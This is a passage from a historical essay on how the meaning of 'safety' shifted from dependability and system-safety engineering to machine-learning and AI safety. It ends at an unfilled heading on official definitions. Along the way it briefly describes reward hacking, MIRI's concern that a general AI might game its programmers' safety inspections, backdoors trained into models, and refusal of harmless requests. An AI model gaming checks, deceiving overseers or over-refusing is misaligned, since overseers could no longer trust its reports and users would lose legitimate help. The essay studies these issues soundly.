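# How the meaning of safety in machine learning moved away from dependability engineering

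## What safety meant in dependability engineering

In computing, "safety" had a technical meaning well before anyone applied the word to machine learning. Engineers of critical systems treated it as one property among several. These systems are computers whose failure can kill people or do comparable damage, such as those in aircraft, nuclear plants or radiotherapy machines. The engineers distinguished safety from reliability, which is how consistently a system does its job, and from security, which is protection against unauthorised access or action. Researchers, companies and governments now use "AI safety" more broadly, for any work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. That includes stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon, checking that a hiring model does not mark women down, keeping intruders out of a company's servers, and lowering the chance that some future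 system escapes human control.

That older vocabulary comes from two groups of engineers who did not fully agree. One group worked on fault-tolerant computers and grouped its concerns under "dependability". The other worked on weapons, spacecraft and industrial plant, called its field "system safety", and took accidents as its starting point.

### Dependability and its attributes

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Algirdas Avižienis, Jean-Claude Laprie, Brian Randell and Carl Landwehr, set out the dependability vocabulary in its fullest form. It completed work that began in 1980, when the IEEE Computer Society and the International Federation for Information Processing formed a joint committee on "Fundamental Concepts and Terminology". The committee produced seven position papers in 1982. Laprie published a synthesis in 1985, and a book in five languages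 followed in 1992.

"Dependability" was deliberately chosen as an umbrella term. According to *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993), a survey of the competing schools, it offered a way to avoid the specialised meanings that words like "reliability" had acquired. But one international standard still gave it a narrower meaning, defining it mostly in terms of availability. Avižienis and colleagues trace that definition to the telephone companies, whose main concern at the time was whether the line worked.

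The 2004 paper contains two definitions of dependability. The original one is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". It stresses "justifiably", so a system that happens to work is dependable only if somebody has grounds for relying on it. The alternative definition is the ability to avoid service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. According to Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, the field needed this second definition because systems usually do fail at some point, and engineers need a criterion for deciding whether a system that has failed is still dependable.

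Under this umbrella sit five attributes:

- Availability is readiness for correct service.
- Reliability is continuity of correct service.
- Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for the users and the environment.
- Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system.
- Maintainability is the ability to undergo modifications and repairs.

The paper leaves security off the list because it defines security as a combination of attributes. Two are among the five: availability, for authorised actions only, and integrity, in the sense that no unauthorised alterations occur. The third is confidentiality, the absence of unauthorised disclosure of information. A stolen password can therefore compromise a system's security without affecting its reliability. No application needs every attribute to the same degree, and no system has any of them absolutely, so the paper recommends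 interpreting them all in terms of probability.

### Fault, error, failure

The taxonomy describes how things go wrong as a causal chain with three distinct stages: fault, error and failure. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, a 2001 forerunner of the taxonomy by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, illustrates the chain with a programmer's mistake, and the same pattern applies to a car.

Suppose a car's software calculates how early to brake, and a programmer has typed in the wrong friction value for wet roads. The wrong value in the code is a *fault*. On dry roads the software never reads it, so the fault lies dormant, possibly for years. When it rains, the software reads the value and computes a braking distance of 40 metres instead of the correct 60. That wrong distance is an *error*, the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. If the driver brakes first, the software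 overwrites the distance on its next cycle and the error disappears. A *failure* occurs if the car instead starts braking 20 metres too late, because the error has then affected the service the car delivers.

Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure depends on where an engineer draws the boundary of the system. If the engineer treats the distance calculation as a component in its own right, its wrong answer is a failure of that component and a fault in the car. A car with a second, independent obstacle sensor might still brake in time, in which case the component's failure would not cause the car to fail.

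Failures also differ in severity, and Avižienis and colleagues define the two ends of the scale by comparing the harm a failure does with the benefit of correct service. In a minor failure, the two are about equal. In a catastrophic failure, the harm is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit, or too great to compare with it. A car that won't start and makes its passenger late for work has had a minor failure, while a car that runs someone over has had a catastrophic one. "Catastrophic" therefore covers much smaller harms here than it later did in discussions of AI, where it can mean deaths on the scale of a pandemic or worse. A *fail-safe* system is one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor.

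### The means, and why the attributes pull apart

Engineers have four means of achieving dependability. Fault prevention keeps faults out of a system through measures such as design rules and disciplined programming languages. Fault tolerance keeps the service correct despite the faults that get in, for example by running a calculation on three machines and taking the majority answer. Fault removal finds and corrects faults by testing, inspection or proof. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain and what they are likely to do. The four are meant to be used together because each is imperfect. Prevention lets some faults through, removal misses some and occasionally introduces new ones, and fault-tolerance mechanisms can themselves be faulty.

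Fault forecasting is the weakest of the four means of achieving dependability where safety is concerned. Avižienis and colleagues concede that the field had no accepted probabilistic basis for evaluating some attributes, such as safety with respect to accidental development faults (roughly, how likely a bug is to kill someone). In practice, assessors graded the process used to build the system instead. Evidence from tests was also limited by its coverage, the taxonomy's term for how well the test situations represent those the system will meet in use.

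The attributes can also conflict, as availability and safety do in an example Rushby takes from Nancy Leveson, a leading figure in bringing system safety to software. A program guards a nuclear reactor by checking a series of measurements and marking each one as "tripped" if it is out of range. Certain combinations of trips shut the reactor down. The obvious way to write the program is to start with every measurement untripped and mark the ones that are out of range. If that program stalls halfway, it may leave a dangerous reading unchecked and the reactor running. Leveson's version starts with every measurement tripped and clears each one only after checking that it is in range. If this version stalls, the reactor shuts down unnecessarily, and the plant stops producing power but nobody is hurt.

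### System safety

Leveson's program belongs to a tradition older than the 1980 committee. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882A* (1977) already described identifying hazards early and eliminating or controlling them as the main contribution of system safety. A later version, quoted in Fairley, Pyster and Squires's *System Safety*, aims for "acceptable risk" rather than zero risk, within the constraints of operational effectiveness, time and cost.

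Safety's central terms differ from those of dependability. An accident, or mishap, is an unplanned event that causes death, injury, illness, property damage or environmental harm. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to an accident. Risk combines how bad the accident could be with how likely the hazard is to lead to it. Rushby gives the example of air traffic control, where the accident to avoid is a mid-air collision. Whether two aircraft collide depends partly on how alert the pilots are. A traffic control system can't control that, but it can keep aircraft apart, so the hazard for its designers to control is two aircraft coming closer than, say, two miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically.

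After naming a hazard, the analyst reasons backwards to what could cause it, and also forwards from imagined breakdowns, such as the altitude transponder failing, to their consequences. Rushby reports an early trial on software in which Leveson and Harvey applied backward reasoning to a spacecraft's flight and telemetry program of just over 1,250 lines. In two days they found a sequence of events that could have destroyed the craft, which an independent group had missed when testing the program. The trial shows that backward reasoning can find problems that testing misses, but a single program is little evidence of how often it does.

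Civilian industry has its own version of the approach in IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC (2004), a basic guide to the standard, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of physical injury or damage to people's health, including indirect harm from damage to property or the environment. The guide gives the example of a machine with a spinning blade under a hinged cover. Hazard analysis produces the requirement that when the cover rises by 5 millimetres, the motor must cut out and a brake must stop the blade within one second. Risk assessment then determines how certain the engineers must be that the blade will stop as required, given how badly it could injure someone and how often anyone lifts the cover.

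The standard expresses that certainty in four safety integrity levels. According to IEC's overview of the standard (2022), a function at level 1 cuts risk by a factor of between 10 and 100, and one at level 4 by a factor of between 10,000 and 100,000. If a machine would kill somebody about once in 10 years without protection, a safety function with a risk reduction of 80 lowers the frequency to about once in 800 years, without changing the severity of the harm. IEC defines tolerable risk by the current values of society, so an engineer cannot determine it by examining the machine alone.

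### Reliable and unsafe, safe and unreliable

Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, treats system safety and reliability engineering as separate approaches, and her later book *Engineering a Safer World* explains why at length. She argues that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". To show that it is not sufficient, she cites the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft deployed its legs during its descent to Mars, the movement produced spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The software's engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software shut off the descent engines and the craft crashed. The legs and the software had both met their requirements, but the designers had missed the interaction between them.

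A comparison between two imaginary driverless cars makes the distinction quantitative. Driving function A fails on 1 trip in 1,000, and whenever it fails it brings the car safely to a stop. Function B fails on only 1 trip in 10,000, but one in ten of its failures is a failure to brake at speed. The rate of dangerous events is

$$P(\text{dangerous}) = P(\text{failure}) \times P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{failure}).$$

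For B this comes to 1/10,000 × 1/10, or once in 100,000 trips. For A it is zero.

| In one million trips | Function A | Function B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of any kind | 1,000 | 100 |
| Failures to brake at speed | 0 | 10 |

B is ten times more reliable than the other function, but it is the one that will kill people, so a buyer who compared only their failure rates would choose the wrong one.

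Improving reliability can also improve safety. By the same formula, if B's makers cut its failures tenfold and one in ten is still dangerous, dangerous events also fall tenfold, to one in a million trips. But higher reliability may not mean greater safety when the share of failures that are dangerous differs between two systems, or changes as the makers improve one of them. A's clean record also depends on the assumption that it always stops safely when it fails. A car that halts on a level crossing has not stopped safely, so A's safety depends on the roads as well as the software. A also strands 1,000 passengers per million trips, which is another example of the conflict between availability and safety.

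Safety engineers disagree about how far to separate safety from reliability. In a 2018 mailing-list exchange, Peter Ladkin objected to the claim that researchers at MIT had debunked any correlation between system safety and the reliability of components, calling it "somewhat misleading". Sherwood then defended Leveson's formula, a weaker claim, in *Relationship of reliability and safety*. Ladkin seems to be right, since a factor can make an outcome much more likely without being necessary or sufficient for it. An aircraft in flight cannot pull over and stop, for example, so its passengers' safety depends mostly on the reliability of the control system.

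### Where the two traditions disagree

The 2001 report by Avižienis and colleagues defines safety as "reliability with respect to catastrophic failures", in effect the expected time until a catastrophic failure. That time is 100,000 trips for car B, and car A never fails catastrophically, so A is safer by this definition. Leveson would reject the definition but would also rank A as safer.

Function C, in a third car, does exactly what its specification requires on every trip. It must hold its speed whenever it detects the lane markings, and the people who wrote the specification did not think of a lorry stranded in fog just beyond the range of the sensors. C drives into the lorry, but its failure rate measured against the specification is still zero.

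In 1993 Rushby argued that if a failure is a departure from the required service, the dependability school's theory could not account for a system that works correctly but is unsafe because its requirements were wrong. He suggested recognising that some requirements are real even though nobody wrote them down. The 2004 taxonomy adopts this suggestion by defining a failure as a departure from the system's *function*, which is what people intend the system to do. A service that complies with a bad specification can therefore still fail. Avižienis and colleagues accept that this makes failures "subjective and disputable" and that identifying them may need human judgement.

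The gap in definitions had mostly closed by 2004, but the two fields still differed in where they looked for problems. In what he admits is close to caricature, Rushby says that the dependability engineer tries to make the system work as well as possible, while the safety engineer tries to limit how badly it can fail. For function C, the dependability engineer would improve the process of writing specifications. The safety engineer would list the collisions that must not happen and work backwards from them, and so might identify the case of the lorry in the fog without waiting for a better specification.

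There is some evidence that faulty requirements are a major cause of incidents. The IEC cites the British safety regulator's study of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. The primary cause lay in the specification in 44% of them, and in design and implementation in 15%. The sample is small and covers only a few industries, and a component may also have failed in the incidents attributed to specification. Still, the figures suggest that safety is not mainly a matter of preventing component failures.

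The traditions also differ over what can be safe. Dependability terms apply at every level, from a single logic gate to a network with its human operators. Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system only, because accidents arise from interactions among its parts, including people. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) extends the point to institutions. Employees whose job is to meet a launch date can compromise safety by doing that job very reliably.

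Neither school gave "safety" one fixed meaning. Rushby observed that the hazard method would also work for secrets, with unauthorised disclosure treated as the accident. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson allows the word to cover any major loss, including the loss of money, information or a mission. This much broader meaning came from within safety engineering, and engineers must still say which losses they mean before the analysis can start. IEC 61508, by contrast, leaves out the precautions needed to keep unauthorised people from interfering with a safety system.

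### Learned models

Both traditions developed around software that people specify and then write. The IEC requires engineers to determine the functional safety requirements fully before they design the safety system. A programmer turns requirements into instructions, and when something goes wrong, an investigator can sometimes identify the faulty instruction or the missing requirement.

In machine learning, by contrast, developers choose a set of examples, a measure of success and a general structure for the model. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until it scores well on the examples. The developers don't write the rule that the model ends up following, and for a task like "recognise a pedestrian" or "answer helpfully", nobody could have written a complete specification.

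The old vocabulary still has uses, but some terms are harder to apply to machine learning than others. "Failure" still works fairly well, since people can often agree that an output was wrong without a specification. "Fault" is harder to apply. When a vision model misses a pedestrian, the cause might lie in the training examples, the measure of success or the training procedure, and there is usually no single number in the model that an engineer could correct. Researchers have since tried to extend the taxonomy to cover such cases. Test coverage was always a problem, and it is a worse one when the input can be anything a person might type.

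The distinction between component and system carries over almost unchanged to machine learning. The *model* is the trained component. The *system* is the model together with the software around it, its users and operators, and the setting in which they use it. A model that misses a pedestrian has failed as a component, and this failure is a fault in the car, which a radar and an emergency brake may or may not catch. In Leveson's terms, the model on its own is neither safe nor unsafe. The same is true of a language model that writes out a chemical procedure, because the hazard depends on who is reading, what else they have, and what would prevent them from carrying it out. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting, so an engineer could not begin one for a model without a stated use and setting.

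Standards bodies have started to adapt to AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers AI inside safety functions and the more conservative use of a conventional safety function to guard equipment that an AI controls. Voting on part 1 of a third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to the listing for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association says it expects publication in early 2027. BSI's draft of part 1 sorts AI software into three technology classes. The standard applies to class I as it stands, but to class II only with extra requirements from another specification, one part of which was still an ISO/IEC draft in April 2026. For class III, the draft scope extends integrity levels to the hardware that runs the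 software but makes no provision for the software itself.

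## How machine learning researchers took up the word, up to 2021

Engineers began asking how to certify AI programs decades before these standards. In the 1980s such programs were mostly expert systems, which apply rules that developers draw from human experts, and NASA paid for a study of how to check them. The study, *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (Rushby, 1988), found that the usual methods were hard to apply because testers need a statement of what a program ought to do. Expert systems rarely came with one, since developers kept adding rules until the program seemed to work. If the program then misdiagnosed a faulty engine, its users might not find out until somebody took the engine apart.

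Rushby suggested stating two levels of competence for such a system. The desired level is how well it should perform, usually compared with a human expert. The minimum level is how badly it may perform, and he thought statements of it might resemble system safety specifications. One of his examples was a program that planned how to load tanks and helicopters onto military transport planes. Nobody could easily define the best plan, let alone check that the program had found it. But the plane has to stay balanced while its crew drops heavy cargo by parachute, and a separate program can check that by computing the centre of gravity at every stage as each load moves and falls out.

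A system can do well on the desired level while its minimum level remains unknown. In one test, experts judged 65% of the recommendations of MYCIN, a medical expert system, to be correct, and none of the nine people who took the same test scored above 62.5%. This is good evidence of competence, but it doesn't show how much harm the other 35% could do. Rushby suspected that for serious uses, guaranteed limits on how badly a system could perform might matter more than evidence of how well it usually did. He treated these concerns as matters of "quality", which included safety. A sequel by Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) formally defined consistency, which Rushby had loosely described as equivalent inputs producing equivalent outputs.

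Neural networks made the problem harder, because they contain no written rules for anyone to inspect. In 2003 Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, reported that networks in safety-critical settings had only advisory roles, since nobody had produced a convincing argument that they were safe. Much of the work that claimed to help was really about improving generalisation, meaning accuracy on examples outside the training data. Kurd and Kelly instead sketched a safety case with four claims:

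- The network has learned the right function, or at least a part of it that is safe to use.
- Its behaviour stays predictable and repeatable while it learns.
- It tolerates faulty inputs.
- It does not produce hazardous outputs.

They accepted that supporting these claims could reduce performance. For example, developers might have to stop a network from learning once it was in use.

### Asimov's first law

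Some AI researchers came to safety from science fiction instead. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, started from Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They worked on automated planning, in which a program finds a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and they worried that a program might do damage in reaching it. For example, a software agent told to reduce disk use below 90% might delete irreplaceable files.

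Their remedy was a constraint called `dont-disturb`. Let $W_0$ describe the world before the agent acts, and $W_j$ the world after its $j$th action. A plan satisfies `dont-disturb(C)` if, after every action and for every choice $\theta$ of the objects that $C$ is about,

$$W_0 \models C\theta \;\Rightarrow\; W_j \models C\theta.$$

In words, if $C$ was true of a file at the start, it must still be true of that file after each step. Weld and Etzioni call an agent "safe" when it is guaranteed to obey all such constraints. Suppose a user forbids the agent to delete files that have no backup on tape, and then asks it to free disk space. Before deleting such a file, the agent has to copy it to tape. If it can't, it looks for another way to free the space, and if there is none it refuses the order. A weaker constraint, `restore`, requires the agent to tidy up afterwards, but an order overrides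 it when the two conflict.

A safety engineer would recognise the idea of naming forbidden states first and planning around them. But Weld and Etzioni's survey of possible solutions covers utility functions, temporal logic and reactive agents, and does not mention hazard analysis. They also greatly simplified the problem by assuming that the agent knows everything relevant about the initial state of the world, can predict exactly what its actions will do, and is the only source of change.

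### Superintelligence and "friendly AI"

People who worried about machines more intelligent than humans had their own term, "friendly AI". Blake, Stahl and Fairweather, in *Robot Ethics*, credit it to the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The same people also used the vocabulary of safety. In their 2011 draft *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, included a section on ensuring that AI "operates safely" as it approaches human intelligence.

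By 2014 the institute was borrowing directly from engineering. MIRI (2014) equated friendly AI with autonomous, "high-assurance" artificial general intelligence (software that can pursue goals in a very wide range of situations). It cited Rushby on safety cases, Weld and Etzioni, and work on verifying Air Force systems. MIRI also argued that the borrowed methods might fail because a general intelligence, unlike a brake, would have a model of its programmers and might work out that it could achieve its goals better if it passed their safety inspections. It could then choose actions that made it look safer than it was.

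The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy borrowed more loosely from engineering, arguing for "AI safety engineering" as an alternative to "machine ethics", the project of building machines that make moral judgements. In the MIRI interview *Roman Yampolskiy on AI Safety Engineering*, he compares this approach to product design and asks whether the system strictly follows formal specifications. Leveson would be unlikely to accept that as a test of safety, since the software of the Mars Polar Lander met its requirements and still crashed the spacecraft. In *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) challenged scientists to build systems that provably keep human-friendly values while repeatedly improving themselves, a goal far beyond anything in the engineering standards.

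### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter on AI and a list of research priorities. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) reports that 8,600 people signed the letter, including many AI researchers. The list covered accidents only briefly, as one topic among several. Its title used the words "robust and beneficial" rather than "safety".

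*Concrete Problems*, by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, used the word "safety" in its title. It treated "AI safety" as a common public name for reducing the risk of accidents, which it defined as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". It then described five research problems, using an imaginary cleaning robot as an example.

Two of the problems come from giving the robot the wrong objective. If it is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, it may knock over a vase on the way, which is a *negative side effect*. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision, which is *reward hacking*. *Scalable oversight* deals with objectives that are right but take a lot of effort to check. The robot could ask people whether each object it finds is rubbish, but they wouldn't tolerate so many questions, so it has to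 generalise from a few answers. The remaining two problems can arise even when the objective is correct. *Safe exploration* means avoiding disastrous experiments while learning, such as putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. *Robustness to distributional shift* means coping with conditions unlike those in training, such as a factory floor when the robot was trained in an office.

The problem of side effects in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is close to Weld and Etzioni's, but the paper assumes that no user can list every vase in advance. A simple alternative is to penalise any change, in proportion to the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the present state of the world and its initial state. A robot with that penalty would also try to stop everybody else from changing anything, a difficulty Weld and Etzioni had avoided by assuming that only the agent changes the world. It would be better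 to compare the present with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is hard to define for a robot that is carrying a heavy box. The paper also considers penalising the robot's influence over its surroundings, but finds that one standard measure fails badly, because it counts a button that cuts the power to a million houses as one bit of influence, since the robot can only press it or not press it.

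In system safety, an accident is an unplanned event that causes a loss. Amodei and colleagues use the word for harmful behavior that the designer did not intend and that results from mistakes in building a learned system. Their "accident" is closer to what Avižienis and colleagues called a failure, a departure from what people meant the system to do, except that an accident must also be harmful. They also begin with the ways training can go wrong and ask what harm might follow, whereas safety engineers doing hazard analysis often begin with the harm and work back to its causes.

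Near its end, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) acknowledges related engineering work by a "cyber-physical systems community", which studies the safety and security of systems that act in the physical world. The paper praises that community's formal verification of the US aircraft collision avoidance system, but adds that the community had not done much with modern machine learning, where formal verification is often not feasible. The paper also distinguishes its approach from that of a "futurist community" that included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), partly because that group had not worked much on modern machine learning either.

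The influential 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related problems. Its use of "AI safety" therefore left out most of what the term later covered. The paper classes a criminal's attempt to fool a face recognition system as a security problem, because the system under attack is legitimate, and classes training a system to break into websites as abuse of machine learning.

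"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledged that accidents overlapped with topics such as fairness, so the boundary between them was never quite firm. In a conversation published by Conn (2016) in *Transcript*, Dario Amodei, the paper's first author, explained how he had become interested in safety. One of his examples was Google's photo software, which had labelled people of colour as gorillas. The harm was unintended, which made it an accident by the paper's definition, but the labelling was also obviously unfair.

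### How security came in

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to make a model get it wrong. In the version that researchers have studied most, the attacker takes an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$, and looks for a change $\delta$ such that the model $h$ makes a mistake:

$$h(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_p \leq \varepsilon.$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small, often too small for a person to see. In the older vocabulary this is a security problem, because an attacker makes the change. To a machine learning researcher it also looks like an extreme case of distributional shift. Snow on a road sign can expose the same weakness in a model as a carefully chosen sticker, but snow falls at random, whereas an attacker searches for the change that does the most damage.

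Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, grouped adversarial attacks and rare events under "robustness". Two of the four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also written *Concrete Problems*, so the change in scope was not simply due to different people using the word. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that training a model to withstand the worst an attacker can do may also prepare it for rare events, such as a traffic officer holding a stop sign upside down. They also thought research had focused too much on small values of $\delta$, the change an attacker makes to an input. Someone writing a malicious program, for example, only has to get it past the detector and need not make it resemble any harmless program.

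| Concern | Amodei and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives that miss what people want | A safety problem | "Alignment" |
| Conditions unlike those in training | A safety problem | "Robustness" |
| Attacks on a model | A related problem, "security" | "Robustness" |
| Misuse of a model | A related problem, "abuse" | Partly "monitoring" |

Monitoring also includes finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker has trained into a model. For example, a face recognition system that guards a building might work normally except that it lets in anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. Monitoring covers less adversarial problems too, such as calibration. When a calibrated model predicts a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. In the fourth area, "systemic safety", researchers use machine learning to reduce wider risks to how people handle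 these systems, including cyberattacks.

Hendrycks and colleagues define the field as research "aimed at making the adoption of ML more beneficial", with an emphasis on long-term and rare risks. Engineers define safety by the harm it excludes, whereas a definition based on benefit could, taken literally, include work on a more accurate cancer test. Hendrycks and colleagues limit theirs by concentrating on problems where more capable models are likely to be less safe, or which are likely to get harder within the decade. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* sets no such limit and defines AI safety as the study of all possible dangers and harmful effects of AI.

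Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) also drew on security, proposing in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* to improve AI safety with ideas from cybersecurity. They thought failures of existing AI were about as serious as ordinary security failures, but that a failure of general AI would be different in kind.

### Safety and dependability in 2021

The research communities were even further apart than these definitions might suggest. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) compared AI safety, fair machine learning and "human-in-the-loop autonomy", their name for work on robots and cyber-physical systems that takes human behaviour into account. They found that the three fields had overlapping problems but exchanged little. Fair machine learning had its own conference, for example, while AI safety had only workshops and panels at larger conferences.

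In their account, each subfield had grown up around a particular danger. For fair machine learning it was inequity, and for human-in-the-loop autonomy, which had inherited methods from control theory and aerospace, it was accidents. For AI safety it was human extinction, even though *Concrete Problems* had defined its subject as accidents five years earlier. One of them worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, which they name as a safety laboratory, so the account came partly from inside the field. Still, they were comparing histories and research agendas, which are better evidence of how the subfields saw themselves than of how often their members read each other's work.

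"Dependability" was changing too. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, reviewed some 300 papers and tried to connect them with engineering standards, including IEC 61508. They treat safety as a property of the whole system, as Leveson does, and dependability as a property of a component. For a learned model, they define dependability as the ability to minimise prediction error at test time. The basic quantity is the model's error rate, the chance that its answer $h(x)$ to a randomly chosen input $x$ differs from the correct label $y$:

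$$R(h) = P\big(h(x)\neq y\big).$$

The formula is much narrower than "service that can justifiably be trusted". Like the failure rates of the two imaginary driverless cars, $R(h)$ counts every mistake equally, so a detector that sees pedestrians in shadows can score the same as one that misses real pedestrians. It also leaves out availability, maintainability and the grounds for trust that "justifiably" had required. It measures only generalisation, which Kurd and Kelly had complained that researchers were offering in place of safety arguments.

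Mohseni and colleagues note that engineering guidelines draw an older distinction between safety hazards, such as natural disturbances, and security hazards, which an attacker creates. They add that machine learning papers often use "safety" loosely for resistance to attack. They still include defences against attack among their own safety strategies, and count adversarial error as one of three kinds of prediction error. This may have been a practical choice, since they were sorting techniques for improving models and the same techniques often help with both kinds of hazard. They also had reason to think that existing standards would not be enough, and they cite an analysis of car software in which about 40% of safety methods did not apply to machine learning.

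### Drift or adoption

David Krueger, a founding research director of the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a more political explanation of how the word spread. He belongs to the community that worries about human extinction from AI, and he thinks "AI safety" came into use around 2015 as an effort to make that worry respectable by broadening it to include concerns such as self-driving car crashes. He gives *Concrete Problems* as an example.

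*Concrete Problems* said that public discussion of accidents had focused on extreme scenarios, and that it was usually more productive to frame the subject around practical problems. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute. By about 2017, people who feared catastrophe were openly recommending the term "AI accidents" over "AI risk", partly because sceptics would find it easier to accept.

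But the word was in use well before 2015, among planning researchers as well as people worried about superintelligence. Amodei also gave a different account of his motives, telling Conn's listeners that his concern began with systems that failed unpredictably, such as speech recognisers that worked well on clear American speech and terribly on accents or background noise. He had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he thought researchers should stick for now to systems like those they were already building. Krueger may well be right about why some people promoted the term, but that doesn't show that the choice of problems in *Concrete Problems* was cover for a concern about extinction.

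Both accounts make it unlikely that the main change was a gradual drift within engineering. Amodei named two sources for the paper, the scattered machine learning literature and the writing on superintelligence, and neither was dependability engineering. He and his co-authors took up a word that people outside safety engineering were already using and gave it their own technical meaning, rather than loosening Laprie's or Leveson's definition. The word "dependability" is a better example of drift, because Mohseni and colleagues started from engineering standards and ended with a measure of prediction error.

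In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger wrote that "AI alignment" had recently overtaken "AI safety" as the most common name for technical work on existential risk. Some of his colleagues promoted "AI existential safety" instead, to resist the dilution of "AI safety" that had seemed useful a few years earlier.

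## How companies and governments widened it, 2022 to 2026

Chatbots gave "AI safety" a more everyday meaning. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months millions of people were using a machine learning system that discussed almost anything but declined some requests. To many of them, a model was safe if it declined the right requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. Governments adopted the term in 2023 and broadened it further. By March 2024, it covered human extinction, algorithmic bias and the lack of diversity in AI-generated images, according to *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (Albergotti, 2024).

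### Safety as refusal

Companies were training models to turn down harmful requests before ChatGPT appeared. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had proposed in 2021 that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described how the company trained for helpfulness and harmlessness. Hired workers talked to a model that offered two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, which told the researchers what to train against. A second model then learned to give each reply a score $s$ that predicted which of two replies, A or B, people would prefer:

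$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

The prediction is 50% when the scores are equal and 88% when A is two points ahead. Finally, the researchers trained the chatbot to write replies that scored well.

Anthropic's researchers largely left it to their workers to decide what counted as harmful, so "harmless" meant whatever the workers' choices between pairs of replies implied. A safety engineer would have named the accidents to avoid before starting. Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflicted, and a scoring model trained mainly on one did worse than chance at predicting people's choices on the other. The easiest way to be harmless is to say nothing useful, and in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that their workers had been rewarding evasive replies. They trained the next model to explain its objections instead.

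In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI included refusal among its safety metrics, reporting that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for disallowed content. During training, an automatic grader had rewarded the model for refusing to give illicit advice and for not refusing plainly harmless questions.

A chatbot that refuses a request gives up some availability to avoid a worse outcome, as Leveson's reactor program does when it shuts the plant down because a check is incomplete. Measuring how often models refuse harmless requests has become its own research problem. But refusing is not always safe. If a parent asks what to do about a child who has swallowed drain cleaner, a model that won't discuss poisons may do more harm than one that answers.

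Companies also published lists of what their models should avoid. Llama Guard 3, which Meta released in 2024, is a model that reads a user's request or a chatbot's reply and labels it "safe" or "unsafe". If the label is "unsafe", it also names the category of harm. Meta based its 14 categories on a list from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Grouped by subject, they are:

| Subject | Meta's categories |
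|---|---|
| Crime and weapons | Violent crimes; non-violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; indiscriminate weapons; code interpreter abuse |
| Harm to the user | Suicide and self-harm; specialised advice |
| Harm to other people | Hate; defamation; privacy; intellectual property |
| Other content | Sexual content; elections |

"Specialised advice" means medical, legal or financial advice, and "elections" means false information about how, when or where to vote. A safety engineer would recognise some of these concerns, such as weapons. Defamation and copyright infringement are legal injuries, which a company might want to avoid for its own sake as well as the victim's. The list has no category for a model that is merely unreliable, ranks job applicants unfairly, or works against its operators.

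Llama Guard also labels a piece of text "safe", although the danger of a chemical procedure depends partly on who is reading it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper on a version of this problem, argued that training a model either to comply or to refuse works badly for subjects such as biology, where a general answer is harmless and a detailed one may not be. OpenAI's researchers trained models to give the most helpful answer that stayed within the safety policy. This made refusal less central, but safety was still a property of the model's output.

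### Official definitions, 2023 to 2026

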